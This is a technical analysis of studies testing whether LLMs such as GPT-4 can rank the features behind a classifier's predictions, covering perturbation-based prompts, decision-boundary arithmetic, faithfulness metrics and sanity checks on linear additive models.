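The prompt gives outputs only as classes, so they are informative only if some perturbations cross the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance h from x. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a perturbation across, and that part is normal with standard deviation 0.1 regardless of the number of features. The share of perturbations that cross is therefore Φ(−h/0.1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this relation to calculate the distance to the boundary from the error rate: if a linear model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image when the noise has standard deviation 0.1, its boundary is about 0.23 away.

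For example, a logistic regression might have coefficients 10, −4, 2 and 1 for features A to D. The coefficient vector then has length √(100 + 16 + 4 + 1) = 11, so h is the log-odds of the prediction divided by 11.

| Distance h | f's probability for its predicted class | Share of draws that cross | Expected crossings in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 16% | 1,587 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.3% | 228 |
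| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

Prompts contain eight examples from the other class, on average, when the input is up to about 0.32 from the decision boundary. At 0.4, about three in four prompts contain none. With a flatter model, this happens at lower confidence. If all four coefficients were halved, a prediction with a probability of 0.90 would already be 0.4 from the boundary.

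If none of the sixteen outputs changes, they are compatible with every possible ranking of the features. The LLM can learn from them only that f kept its prediction under these perturbations.

The inputs in such a prompt do contain some information about the ranking, because f's confidence determined which draws to include. All sixteen moved x unusually far from the boundary. In the example, if x is in class 1, they raise A by 0.29 on average, lower B by 0.12, and raise C and D by 0.06 and 0.03. Someone who knew the selection rule could infer the ranking from these averages, but the prompt does not include the rule.

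### What the class means reveal

With both classes in the prompt, a flat boundary makes the ranking easy to extract. Let n be the boundary's normal, the direction of length 1 perpendicular to it. Split each perturbation into two parts, δ = t·n + r, where t is the distance moved along the normal and r is the movement parallel to the boundary. The class depends only on t. Because the noise is normal with equal width on every feature, r is independent of t and averages zero in both classes. Subtracting one class mean from the other therefore cancels r:

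mean of δ in class 1 − mean of δ in class 0 = (t̄₁ − t̄₀) · n,

where t̄₁ and t̄₀ are the average values of t in the two classes. The normal is the coefficient vector divided by its length, here (10, −4, 2, 1)/11, so ordering the features by the size of this difference gives the ranking by coefficient.

Selecting confident points helps because it increases the difference between the two means. In a logistic regression, confidence depends only on distance from the boundary, so the selection affects t but not r. The eight most extreme draws out of 10,000 on one side lie on average 3.43 standard deviations from the centre. With h = 0.1, this makes t̄₁ − t̄₀ about 0.69, compared with 0.18 for eight random draws from each class.

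| Feature | Coefficient | Expected difference, 8 random draws per class | Expected difference, 8 most confident per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| B | −4 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| C | 2 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| D | 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Under either selection, with eight points in each class, the parallel movement r adds to each difference an error with a standard deviation of up to 0.05. Random draws would put C above D in slightly more than half of prompts, while confident draws do so in about four out of five. The sixteen confident examples are more informative than sixteen ordinary perturbations because f's outputs on the other 9,984 were also used to choose them.

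Kroeger and colleagues print all sixteen examples from a prompt for one case in Blood, a dataset with four features, and the examples fit this arithmetic. The differences between the class means are about −0.58 for A, 0.11 for B, 0.34 for C and 0.05 for D. Ranking the features by the absolute size of these differences gives A, C, B, D, which is the true ranking of the logistic regression's coefficients. GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used by default, also answered correctly. The vector of differences has length 0.68, almost exactly the length expected from the eight most confident draws on each side.

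More features make the task harder. Adult, an income dataset, has thirteen features. In one of its printed prompts, which shows eleven examples, the class means differ by 0.65 for feature D. The next largest differences are 0.15, for I and A, with a sampling error of about 0.06. For C, which is second in the true ranking, the difference is only 0.01. Even a perfect comparison of means would therefore identify D with confidence but get second place wrong.

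Sixteen examples are also too few to test the flatness assumption when there are thirteen features. If sixteen points in general position are assigned to two classes by coin toss, a plane can separate the classes perfectly more than 99.9% of the time. With four features, as in a Blood prompt, the figure is about 6%, so checking whether a plane separates the classes could reveal a strongly curved boundary.

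### When the boundary curves

Selecting by confidence can reverse the ranking when the boundary is not flat. Suppose the input is at the origin and f assigns class 1 when the score x₁ + 10x₂³ is positive, with more confidence the further the score is from zero. This is the earlier cubic example with the cubic term doubled. Near the origin, the boundary is almost perpendicular to the x₁ axis, and at the origin the score's slope in x₂ is zero.

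| Draws used, with noise width 0.1 | Difference of class means, x₁ | Difference of class means, x₂ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | x₁ |
| 8 most confident per class | 0.28 | 0.62 | x₂ |

A step of 0.1, the typical size of the noise, changes the score by 0.1 when taken in x₁ but by only 0.01 when taken in x₂. A step of 0.34 changes it by 0.34 in x₁ and 0.39 in x₂. The most confident points are mostly those with an unusually large x₂, so even an LLM that compared the class means correctly would rank x₂ first.

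The noise width of 0.1 thus understates the size of the neighbourhood shown to the LLM. The gap grows with the number of draws, because the extremes of a larger sample lie further out. With 1,000 draws, the eight most confident points on each side of a flat boundary lie about 0.27 from x along the normal, compared with 0.34 for 10,000. In an ordinary linear fit, more perturbations reduce the sampling error without changing the neighbourhood. Here they also widen the neighbourhood, so the boundary has to be flat over a larger region.

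A flat boundary also does not fully justify the selection. If f's confidence varies along the boundary as well as away from it, the selected points can differ between classes in features that do not affect the class. This cannot happen with logistic regression, but it can with a neural network.

### What the LLM computes

The method does not make the LLM fit a linear model. The flat boundary suggests that sixteen examples contain enough information to rank the features, but not that the LLM will recover the ranking. LIME minimises a stated loss and returns coefficients, so a user can test the surrogate on new perturbations. The LLM returns a ranked list of feature names with some text. This does not predict outputs, so neither R² nor infidelity applies to it.

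The replies that Kroeger and colleagues print suggest several informal procedures. For another case from the Blood dataset, GPT-4 checked, one feature at a time, whether the output tended to change when the feature rose or fell. It reasonably described D's effect as inconsistent, but ranked the features A, B, C, D, when the true order was again A, C, B, D. For one case from the Adult dataset, it looked for features that changed a lot in the examples where the output changed.

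For the Adult prompt with eleven printed examples, GPT-4 first wrote that it could not answer accurately from the data, then guessed features D, F, G, J and K based on the size of the changes. It got the top feature right and most of the next four wrong. The guess also matched the sizes poorly, since J changes less in the printed examples than ten of the other twelve features.

Guessing which features matter from the size of their changes alone works better than chance, again because of the selection. Before selection, every feature has changes of the same typical size, so size gives no information about f. Among the most confident points, features with large coefficients have larger changes. In that Adult prompt, D changes by 0.32 on average, and no other feature changes by more than 0.15. An LLM could therefore identify the top feature without using the outputs, so getting it right is weak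 evidence that the LLM has approximated f.

Perturb+Guide ICL comes closer to specifying a valid calculation. When the noise is independent and equally wide on every feature and the boundary is flat, a feature's correlation with the class increases with the size of its coefficient. Selecting confident points from a logistic regression preserves that order. An LLM that calculated the thirteen correlations accurately would do as well as one that compared class means. However, the instructions only require a rating from 0 to 100, and the script checks only the format of the last line.

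The method also extends to text, where the prompt lists removed words instead of numerical changes. For the film-review sentence "It looked like a wonderful story", GPT-4 named "it" as the most important word, saying that removing it had changed the output both times. In the printed prompt, the output does not change when "it" alone is removed, but it does change when "looked" alone is removed. GPT-4 misread the examples, so a curved boundary cannot explain the error.

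*Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer* applies the same premise to source code. Its prompt asks for the five most relevant lines in each of two code snippets, and the stated expectation is that, with enough perturbations, the LLM can represent a simplified version of the explained model. The Taylor argument covers neither words nor whole lines of code, so the case for a flat boundary is weaker here than it is for numbers. Again, it is only an expectation that the LLM will perform a suitable calculation when given suitable data.

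### Explain ICL

The third strategy drops perturbations. Kroeger and colleagues run f on a few random inputs from data set aside for this purpose, then rank the features for each input with an existing method such as LIME or SHAP. The prompt lists these inputs with their outputs and rankings, then gives a new input and its output and asks the LLM for the ranking. With four examples, GPT-4 came close to the method it imitated on most comparisons.

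Explain ICL does not itself assume linearity, but it inherits the assumptions of the method that produced the examples. If LIME used too wide a neighbourhood, the LLM learns to reproduce rankings for that neighbourhood. The only information in the prompt about how f behaves around the new input is the predicted class.

The difficulty of the task depends on f and on the explanation method. When f is a logistic regression and the examples contain gradient rankings, every ranking is the same because the coefficients do not depend on the input, so the LLM only has to copy a ranking from the examples. SHAP rankings of the same model vary with the feature values, and the LLM has to work out how. For f = x₁² + x₂² − 1, gradient rankings put the feature with the larger absolute value first. An LLM might infer that rule from a few examples and apply it correctly to a new input. For a neural network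 with many features, there may be no rule that simple, and four examples from elsewhere in the data give little information about the slopes at the new point.

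## How faithful the In-Context Explainers rankings were

Kroeger and colleagues conclude that LLMs can explain other models about as faithfully as several standard methods. They ran their tests in 2023 and 2024, mainly on GPT-4, so the results describe LLMs that are now several generations old. The scores support the narrower conclusion that GPT-4 usually found the most important feature when the model was close to linear near the input, but was much less reliable at ranking the features after it.

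### The tests

For tabular data, the team explained 100 test cases from each of four datasets: Blood (4 features, on whether blood donors return), Recidivism (6, on defendants released on bail), Credit (10, on credit card default) and Adult (13, on income). They also describe a fifth dataset, HELOC, but their results tables omit it. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and two neural networks, one with three hidden layers and one with six. For text, they trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in LLMs, to classify Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

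The comparison methods were LIME, SHAP, four gradient methods and random rankings. One of the gradient methods, gradient-times-input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. LIME used 1,000 perturbations with noise of 0.1 around the input, the same width as in the LLM's prompts, and kept the numerical features instead of converting them to quartiles. These settings avoid LIME's default neighbourhood, which is too wide.

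Feature agreement (FA) and rank agreement (RA) are available only for logistic regression, while prediction gaps (PGI and PGU) are available for every model. Every score in the main comparison is the area under a curve from k = 1 to k = 3. With the usual trapezoid rule, k = 2 gets half the weight, and k = 1 and k = 3 get a quarter each.

### Logistic regression

The table gives feature agreement, then rank agreement, for GPT-4 with the guided prompt (Perturb+Guide ICL). Some of the comparison scores come from the 2023 version, *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*

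| Dataset | GPT-4, guided | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.875 / 0.742 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.723 / 0.556 | 0.502 / 0.232 |
| Recidivism | 0.756 / 0.275 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.473 / 0.217 | 0.308 / 0.127 |
| Credit | 0.646 / 0.594 | 0.988 / 0.985 | 0.212 / 0.161 | 0.173 / 0.095 |
| Adult | 0.669 / 0.622 | 0.963 / 0.953 | 0.387 / 0.150 | 0.130 / 0.053 |

GPT-4 did far better than random but clearly worse than LIME. Plain gradients scored at least 0.999 everywhere, as expected, because the model's gradient is proportional to its coefficients.

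It helps to know what some simple wrong answers would score:

| Answer | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First feature right, next two not in the true top three | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| First two features swapped, third right | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| A, B, C, D on Blood, where the true order is A, C, B, D | 0.750 | 0.583 |

On Credit, the guided prompt found the top feature in 92% of cases. An answer with only that feature right scores 0.583, so the top feature contributes 0.92 × 0.583 ≈ 0.54 to each score. The rest of the ranking adds about 0.11 to the feature agreement and 0.06 to the rank agreement. The unguided prompt (Perturb ICL) found the top feature every time, but its scores in the 2023 version, 0.609 and 0.595, are barely above 0.583. On Adult, too, the top feature accounts for most of the feature agreement, about three quarters. A lender who has to give several reasons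 for a refusal would also need the lower-ranked features to be right.

The result on Blood is weaker than it looks. A logistic regression has one set of coefficients, so the correct ranking is the same for all 100 cases, and listing the features in alphabetical order every time would score 0.750 and 0.583. GPT-4 scored 0.875 and 0.742, which beats alphabetical order by much less than it beats a random ranking. Adult is a better test because its true order begins D, C, I, so alphabetical order would score only 0.083 in feature agreement.

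The Adult results also help to separate the LLM's own errors from those caused by having only sixteen examples. In the Adult prompt analysed earlier, the difference between class means was by far the largest for D. Because the coefficients are the same for every input, comparing class means should identify D in nearly every prompt that contains both classes. The LLM identified the top feature 87% of the time with the guided prompt and 72% with the unguided prompt. Some of the misses may come from prompts with only one class, but the rest are probably the LLM's own errors. Kroeger and colleagues did not score a simple calculation on the same sixteen examples, which would have shown how many misses were due to the LLM.

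Some replies are also missing from the averages. With the unguided prompt, GPT-4 gave no usable answer for 18% of the Adult cases, because it declined to rank the features or the script could not read its reply. Its top-feature score of 0.716 is consistent with 58 correct answers out of 81, so counting the unusable replies as wrong would lower it to about 0.58. The guided prompt produced no unusable replies.

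On Blood, the unguided and guided prompts scored 0.988 and 0.845 for the top feature. The comparison methods' scores are all multiples of 0.01, as expected for 100 cases, but these two scores fit 83 and 71 correct answers out of 84. The Recidivism scores fit a total of 93 cases. Kroeger and colleagues report no unusable GPT-4 replies on either dataset and do not explain the missing cases. If these were inputs whose perturbations never crossed the decision boundary, the LLM's averages cover easier inputs than LIME's do.

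*Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* reports 72.19% accuracy on the most important feature. The abstract describes this figure as an average over four datasets and two kinds of model, but in the body of the paper it is an average over four datasets and three prompting strategies for logistic regression alone. The figure measures feature agreement, which requires coefficients, and only the logistic regression has them.

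### The tied features in Recidivism

With the unguided prompt, GPT-4 identified the top feature in only 1.1% of cases on Recidivism. Random rankings were right in 13%, so GPT-4 must have been making the same mistake repeatedly. Kroeger and colleagues attribute this to two leading features with nearly identical coefficients. They write that GPT-4 generally put both in the top two and then listed them alphabetically, which was the wrong order.

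In the 2023 version, the unguided prompt scored 0.744 in feature agreement and 0.084 in rank agreement. A ranking with the first two features swapped and the third correct would score 0.750 and 0.083. GPT-4 therefore seems to have given the correct top three features in almost every case but reversed the first two.

The swap barely changes the prediction gap. On the logistic regression, the guided prompt had a PGI of 0.103, compared with 0.106 for LIME and the gradients and 0.063 for random rankings. When two coefficients are nearly equal, noise on either feature moves the output by nearly the same amount, so choosing the wrong one at k = 1 barely lowers the score. At k = 2, both orders contain the same two features and get the same score.

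PGI is the better guide here to what the model relies on, because the order of two tied features has no practical meaning. Rank agreement heavily penalizes getting that order wrong. Even a perfect comparison of class means would order two equal coefficients correctly only half the time. If it ranked the third feature correctly, its average rank agreement would be about 0.54.

The guided prompt scored 0.478 in the 2023 version, which looks reasonable when judged against 0.54 rather than 1. In the 2024 revision it scored 0.275 and picked the correct first feature 27% of the time, well below 50%. The running ranking that Kroeger and colleagues added to prevent ties reduced the tendency to rank features alphabetically but did not remove it.

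A ranked list also gives GPT-4 no way to report that two features are equally important. The guided prompt's ratings could show a tie, but the script reads only the final order. Assigning the letters at random in each prompt would have shown how much alphabetical order affected the ranking, but neither version reports such a test.

### Neural networks and the prediction gap

The case for parity with standard methods is strongest on the neural networks. These are the PGI scores for the three-layer network:

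| Dataset | GPT-4, guided | LIME | Gradient | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.104 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Recidivism | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.092 |
| Credit | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.098 | 0.053 |
| Adult | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0.064 |

GPT-4's scores are 90% to 98% of LIME's. On the Blood dataset, the standard errors are about 0.013, so the methods' scores can barely be told apart. Kroeger and colleagues show the six-layer network's results only in a chart, which they interpret the same way.

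PGI makes the rankings look closer to the correct ones than they are. On the logistic regression for Credit, the guided prompt reached 95% of the best PGI (0.186 against 0.195) with a feature agreement of only 0.646. This can happen because the combined effect of independent noise grows with the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. In the earlier model, with coefficients 10, −4, 2 and 1 for features A to D, noise on A alone moves the weighted sum by an amount proportional to 10. Adding noise on B, the correct second feature, raises this to √(100 + 16) ≈ 10.8, and adding it on D instead, the worst choice, gives √(100 + 1) ≈ 10.05. Over k = 1 to 3, the ranking A, D, C gets 95% of the best possible PGI, although its feature agreement is only 0.667. When one coefficient dominates, PGI mostly measures whether the ranking puts that coefficient's feature first.

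The neural-network rankings may have the same weakness without it showing in their scores. These networks have no coefficients from which to calculate feature agreement, but agreement with the gradient's top three features would have been a useful substitute.

PGU is somewhat more sensitive because a missed feature adds to a smaller total. On the Adult network, the guided prompt had a PGU of 0.107 and LIME had 0.078 (lower is better), so GPT-4 left more of the influential features off its list than LIME did.

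Kroeger and colleagues suggest that LLMs may be especially suited to datasets with more features. They report that the LLM's PGI was 145% above the average of SHAP, gradient-times-input and random rankings on Adult and Credit, compared with 21% on Blood and Recidivism. But three features picked at random are much more likely to miss the important ones when there are thirteen to choose from than when there are four, so this average falls as features are added. LIME's advantage over it also grows, from 21% on the Blood network to 221% on the Adult network. GPT-4 scored about the same relative to LIME on both networks, at 90% and 91% of LIME's PGI.

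The networks also seem to have been an easy test of local linearity. Strong curvature within a noise width of 0.1 could make LIME and the plain gradient rank features differently, but their PGI scores are within 0.001 of each other on all four datasets. The networks were probably close to linear at that scale, at least in the features that mattered most. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how faithful an LLM's ranking remains when the decision boundary curves near the input.

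### Review sentences

These are the PGI scores for text, where the perturbations remove words. They are again averages over k = 1 to 3, with standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.045. LIME-16 is LIME restricted to sixteen perturbations.

| Dataset | GPT-4, unguided | GPT-4, guided | LIME | LIME-16 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.300 | 0.349 | 0.382 | 0.380 | 0.271 |
| IMDb | 0.332 | 0.318 | 0.486 | 0.359 | 0.291 |
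| Amazon | 0.409 | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.396 | 0.304 |

On IMDb, neither prompt is clearly better than choosing words at random. The unguided prompt is ahead by 0.041, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.05, assuming the two scores are independent). Comparing the methods sentence by sentence would be more precise, but Kroeger and colleagues do not report that. LIME is ahead of random by 0.195. The unguided prompt does better on PGU, where it scores 0.205 against 0.284 for random words, but on Yelp its PGU is worse than random, 0.293 against 0.251. On PGI, the unguided prompt does best on Amazon, where it leads random by about two standard errors.

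Kroeger and colleagues point out that GPT-4 beat LIME-16 on Amazon, 0.409 to 0.396, but the difference is well within the error. They also stress that GPT-4 beat six attribution methods that work through the network's embedding layer, where words become lists of numbers. This shows little about GPT-4, because all six methods scored below randomly chosen words on IMDb, and five of them did on Amazon.

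The newer GPT-4 preview did not improve the rankings on text. It scored 0.295 on IMDb with the unguided prompt, level with random words, and 0.244 on Yelp with the guided prompt, slightly below random words.

### More examples, worse rankings

The most informative ablation varies the number of examples in the prompt. LIME's agreement with the coefficients improved as it received more perturbations. GPT-4 did poorly with very few examples, but also got worse at the largest prompt size, 64 examples. *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* reports this drop for the logistic regression on Adult, in feature agreement, rank agreement and PGI, under all four prompting strategies.

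This counts against the expectation that more perturbations help an LLM approximate the explained model. More examples contain more information, even though the method adds the most confident ones first, so later ones are less extreme. The earlier logistic regression had coefficients 10, −4, 2 and 1 and an input 0.1 from the boundary. Going from 8 to 32 examples per class there lowers the expected difference in class means for A from 0.62 to 0.55, but halves the sampling error from 0.05 to 0.025. Someone comparing the means would then put C above D in more than nine prompts out of ten, instead of about four out of five.

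Since the information increases, the decline must come from how the LLM handles the prompt. Kroeger and colleagues suggest that it struggles with long prompts or is reluctant to analyse them, and they note that the number of usable replies fell as the prompts grew. If they left unusable replies out of the averages, as the Adult scores suggest, those replies did not lower the scores directly, so the answers GPT-4 did give must have become worse. An LLM that handles long tables of numbers better might not show this decline, so it is not necessarily a fixed property of LLMs.

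The main text of the 2024 revision lists prompt sizes of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32 examples, but the appendix lists 64 instead of 32. The revision also contradicts itself on the effect of chain of thought, in which an LLM reasons before it answers. The prompt encourages this with the phrase "Think about the question". According to the appendix text, leaving the phrase out generally improved the scores on Adult, but according to the chart's caption, including it consistently improved them. The revision reports no consistent effect for Blood.

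Removing the introductory context from the prompt made no significant difference. Raising the temperature hardly changed the scores but led to more refusals. The choice of LLM had a larger effect. On Blood and Adult, the GPT-4 preview generally scored highest, and GPT-4 did better than the open models Llama-2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In the 2023 version, GPT-4's rank agreement on Adult was 48% higher than GPT-3.5's, but its feature agreement was only 5% higher.

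The two versions of the paper word the guided prompt differently, which provides a further ablation, probably an unintended one. The comparison methods have the same scores in both versions, which suggests that the models and test cases were the same. The earlier prompt told the LLM to compare, for each feature, the examples in which that feature rose with those in which it fell.

| Dataset | Rank agreement, 2023 wording | Rank agreement, 2024 wording |
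|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.578 | 0.742 |
| Recidivism | 0.478 | 0.275 |
| Credit | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Adult | 0.716 | 0.622 |

The averages are almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.56, but the scores on three of the four datasets changed by 0.09 to 0.20. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 between the runs, so the wording may not be the only cause. These changes are as large as many of the differences between methods that the paper interprets.

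### Copying another explainer

Explain ICL, the strategy that gives the LLM four finished explanations, produced the highest scores. On the Recidivism logistic regression, GPT-4 imitating LIME reached 0.990 in feature agreement and 0.958 in rank agreement. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because here k runs up to the total number of features. Every complete ranking has perfect feature agreement when k includes all the features, so a random ranking of Adult's thirteen features would average about 0.54 instead of 0.15.

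GPT-4 only had to copy a fixed order when its examples were gradient rankings of a logistic regression. On Adult it scored 0.938 and 0.801, with standard errors of 0.001 or less. Standard errors that small mean that nearly every reply got the same score, which suggests one repeated mistake in the copying or in the script that reads the answers.

Kroeger and colleagues conclude from these tests that four examples are enough for an LLM to mimic any of the six explainers. But their scores compare the LLM's ranking with the coefficients, whereas a test of mimicry would compare it with the explainer's own ranking of the same case. On Adult, SHAP scored 0.662 in feature agreement and GPT-4 imitating SHAP scored 0.676. Both scores are only moderately above chance, so two quite different rankings could produce them.

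In the 2023 version, the authors noticed that the LLM's imitations of SHAP and gradient-times-input sometimes agreed with the coefficients better than the originals did. They took this as a hint that LLMs use internal knowledge to improve an explanation. But features called A, B and C give an LLM little chance to use such knowledge, and on Blood the imitations did worse than the originals. An accurate imitation also repeats the original explainer's errors, so an imitation of SHAP that is closer to the coefficients than SHAP itself is a less accurate imitation.

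Some of the Explain ICL results also conflict. In the 2024 revision, one table reports a rank agreement of 0.978 for GPT-4 imitating LIME on the Blood logistic regression. Another reports a top-feature accuracy of 0.758 for Explain ICL on the same dataset and model. If the first feature is wrong in 24% of cases, rank agreement cannot exceed about 0.87, so the two tables cannot be based on the same replies.

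### What the claim of parity rests on

On tabular data, GPT-4 beat two standard explainers, SHAP and gradient-times-input. Both estimate feature contributions, but the logistic-regression test scores them against the model's coefficients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, explains that KernelSHAP's kernel determines what it estimates, by making the fitted coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

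On Adult, SHAP and gradient-times-input each put the largest coefficient first in only 2% of cases, below the 6% for random rankings. A ranking that correctly orders features by contribution can still score this low. Capital gains, for example, are zero for most people, so they could have the largest coefficient and still contribute almost nothing to most predictions. PGI favours coefficient rankings for the same reason, as the OpenXAI results showed. GPT-4 scored higher than SHAP because it was given changes in the features and asked what drove the output, which is closer to what the reference ranking measures.

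LIME and the plain gradient, two of the methods that estimate slopes, ranked features more faithfully than GPT-4 on every logistic regression model. LIME needed 1,000 runs of the explained model for each explanation, while choosing the LLM's sixteen examples took 10,000.

LIME with sixteen perturbations is a fairer comparison. Kroeger and colleagues claim in the 2023 version that the LLM beat it, but in the 2024 revision they describe the two as similar. The two still work from different data, because the LLM gets specially selected examples and LIME gets probabilities. A cleaner test would give the LLM and a linear fit the same sixteen examples.

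PGI also cannot show whether the neighbourhood was well chosen, because Kroeger and colleagues used noise of 0.1 for the prompts, LIME and PGI. In the earlier example of x₁ + 5x₂³, noise of 0.1 and noise of 0.5 give opposite rankings, and each ranking is supported by PGI computed with the same noise. Reporting PGI at several noise widths would show how far from the input a ranking still holds. For features that can only be 0 or 1, switching the value instead of adding noise would test a change that can occur.

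No one seems to have repeated these experiments with the LLMs of 2025 or 2026. In the closest later test, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) asks LLMs to rank the features behind a credit model's prediction and compares their answers with a reference ranking from the model. In one condition, the LLM names the top four features, because a lender usually gives only a few main reasons. In another, it ranks all the features, and the ranking is scored partly with Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The LLM receives only the applicant's data and the instructions, not a list of perturbations and outputs, so the test can show whether it guesses plausible reasons for a credit decision but not whether newer LLMs have become better at estimating slopes from examples.

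## Feature rankings checked against known contributions

GPT-4's scores on logistic regression came from comparing its rankings with coefficients, which are the same for every input. Contributions change from input to input, so an LLM cannot match them by repeating one ranking. Of the three sets of experiments that compare LLM explanations with contributions, two gave the LLM no perturbations, so a low score in those two does not mean that the LLM misread evidence about the model.

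### Why a linear model rules out curvature

*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) calculates each feature's contribution directly from the model, so it doesn't have to be estimated. In a linear regression with weights w, feature j contributes wⱼxⱼ to the prediction. In a logistic regression, it contributes the same product to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are an exact weighted sum even though the probability is not. The paper calls this product a model-intrinsic additive score, or MIAS. *Evaluating local explanations with MIAS*, a summary by the lead author, adds that comparing an explanation with these scores is fair only if the explainer also gets log-odds instead of probabilities.

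For these models the matrix H in the Taylor formula is zero, so the linear approximation is exact at any distance from x and the decision boundary is flat. A noise-free linear fit on the original features returns the same weights whatever the neighbourhood's centre and width, as long as the perturbations vary in every direction. If an explainer gets the ranking wrong, the cause is therefore not curvature or a badly chosen neighbourhood. The prompt may contain too little evidence, the explainer may misuse it, or the reference may measure something other than what the explainer estimates.

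Rahnama and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, since there is no reason to trust a method on a complicated model if it fails on a simple one. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass does not show how the method performs on models with curvature.

They also apply the check to Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each feature as normally distributed within each class. Its log-odds are the sum of one term per feature, but the terms can be curved. If a feature has mean zero in both classes and standard deviations of 1 and 2, its term is log 2 − 3x²/8, which has a slope of 0 at x = 0 and −1.5 at x = 2. The model is additive but not linear, and its curvature can still make a linear fit misleading. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that much of the literature confuses the two properties. It also argues that SHAP values measure the height of each feature's term,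 so tests that compare them with gradients are ill-posed.

### How the standard methods do on linear models

LIME and SHAP provide a baseline for judging LLMs by this test. Rahnama and colleagues gave each method 5,000 samples per explanation and compared its feature rankings with the rankings by known contribution, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. LIME averaged 0.885 and SHAP 0.920 across 20 linear regressions. Across 20 datasets with logistic regression, they averaged only 0.258 and 0.212, although both methods received the log-odds, which are linear in the features.

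Nearly all of the drop comes from datasets with categorical features, such as a person's occupation. Averaging the published scores separately gives:

| Logistic regression datasets | Number | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| At least one categorical feature | 14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Part of the mismatch between SHAP and the known contributions may come from their different baselines. *Explaining Parametric Additive Models* (2024) argues that a contribution needs a baseline because a prediction can only be high or low relative to something. SHAP measures each feature from its average, while wⱼxⱼ measures it from zero. Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features, so their average is zero, but encoded each category as a column of zeros and ones, whose average is above zero.

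Suppose the column "rents a home" has weight 2, and 40% of people rent. For someone who does not rent, the MIAS is 2 × 0 = 0, so the column ranks last. The exact SHAP value is 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8. If a numerical feature contributes 0.5 under both methods, SHAP ranks the housing column first and MIAS ranks it last. Both rankings are correct, because MIAS measures contributions from a baseline of zero and SHAP measures them from the average. The baseline is probably not the only factor, since the scores for logistic regression fell only slightly when Rahnama and colleagues converted numerical features to categorical ones in synthetic data.

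On two datasets, Donor and Loan, accuracy dropped sharply when the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 7,000. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that more samples may enlarge the neighbourhood, moving the surrogate towards the global model. That could happen with naive Bayes, but in a logistic regression explained in log-odds, the local and global weights are the same, so the drop there must have another cause.

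*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that, with many perturbations, LIME's coefficient for a feature of an additive model depends only on that feature's own term, so a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. However, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* tested LIME, SHAP and other methods on thousands of synthetic tasks and found that all of them eventually fail to recover the features' contributions correctly.

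### LLMs on linear additive models

Menevse, Raza and colleagues (2027) apply the same check to LLMs in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models*, presented in July 2026. Given a structured prompt, the LLM explains individual predictions of models trained on tabular data. Menevse and colleagues score its explanations with MIAS and compare them with LIME's. They vary the number of in-context examples (shots) in the prompt and the number of numerical and categorical features.

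The LLMs did not consistently recover the true contributions. With few shots they performed about as well as LIME, but their performance levelled off or declined as the prompt grew.

Extra shots should make a linear model easier to explain. If each shot pairs feature values with a numerical output, d + 1 shots are usually enough to determine the model, as with perturbations. If each shot pairs feature values with contributions, one can be enough. For example, in the earlier model f = 4x₁ + x₂, a shot at (2, 1) has contributions 8 and 1. Dividing each contribution by its feature's value gives the weights 4 and 1. At a new input, (0.5, 3), the contributions are 2 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. An LLM that copied the order from the shot would wrongly rank x₁ first.

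Once the prompt determines the weights, further shots should not make the answer worse, and distant examples cannot mislead because the model is linear. The decline therefore points to how the LLM handles a longer prompt. Kroeger and colleagues saw a similar decline with many perturbations, though there the LLM was given only the class labels from a logistic regression. With very few shots the cause is less clear, because fewer than d + 1 outputs leave some weights undetermined and even a perfect calculation could fail.

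Performing about as well as LIME also means little on some datasets, because LIME's ranking may be close to random when the model has categorical features and MIAS is the reference. A linear regression fitted to the same shots would be a more informative comparison, because its right answer is known when the model is linear.

### Ranking the reasons for a loan decision

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, used features with real names and three commercial LLMs (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to predict default on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. Each loan has 24 features, including income, loan purpose and credit score. XGBoost adds up many decision trees and can represent interactions between features.

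The reference ranking orders features by coefficient times value for the logistic regression and by SHAP value for XGBoost. In both cases, Geng and colleagues add up the contributions of the columns that belong to one categorical feature before ranking it.

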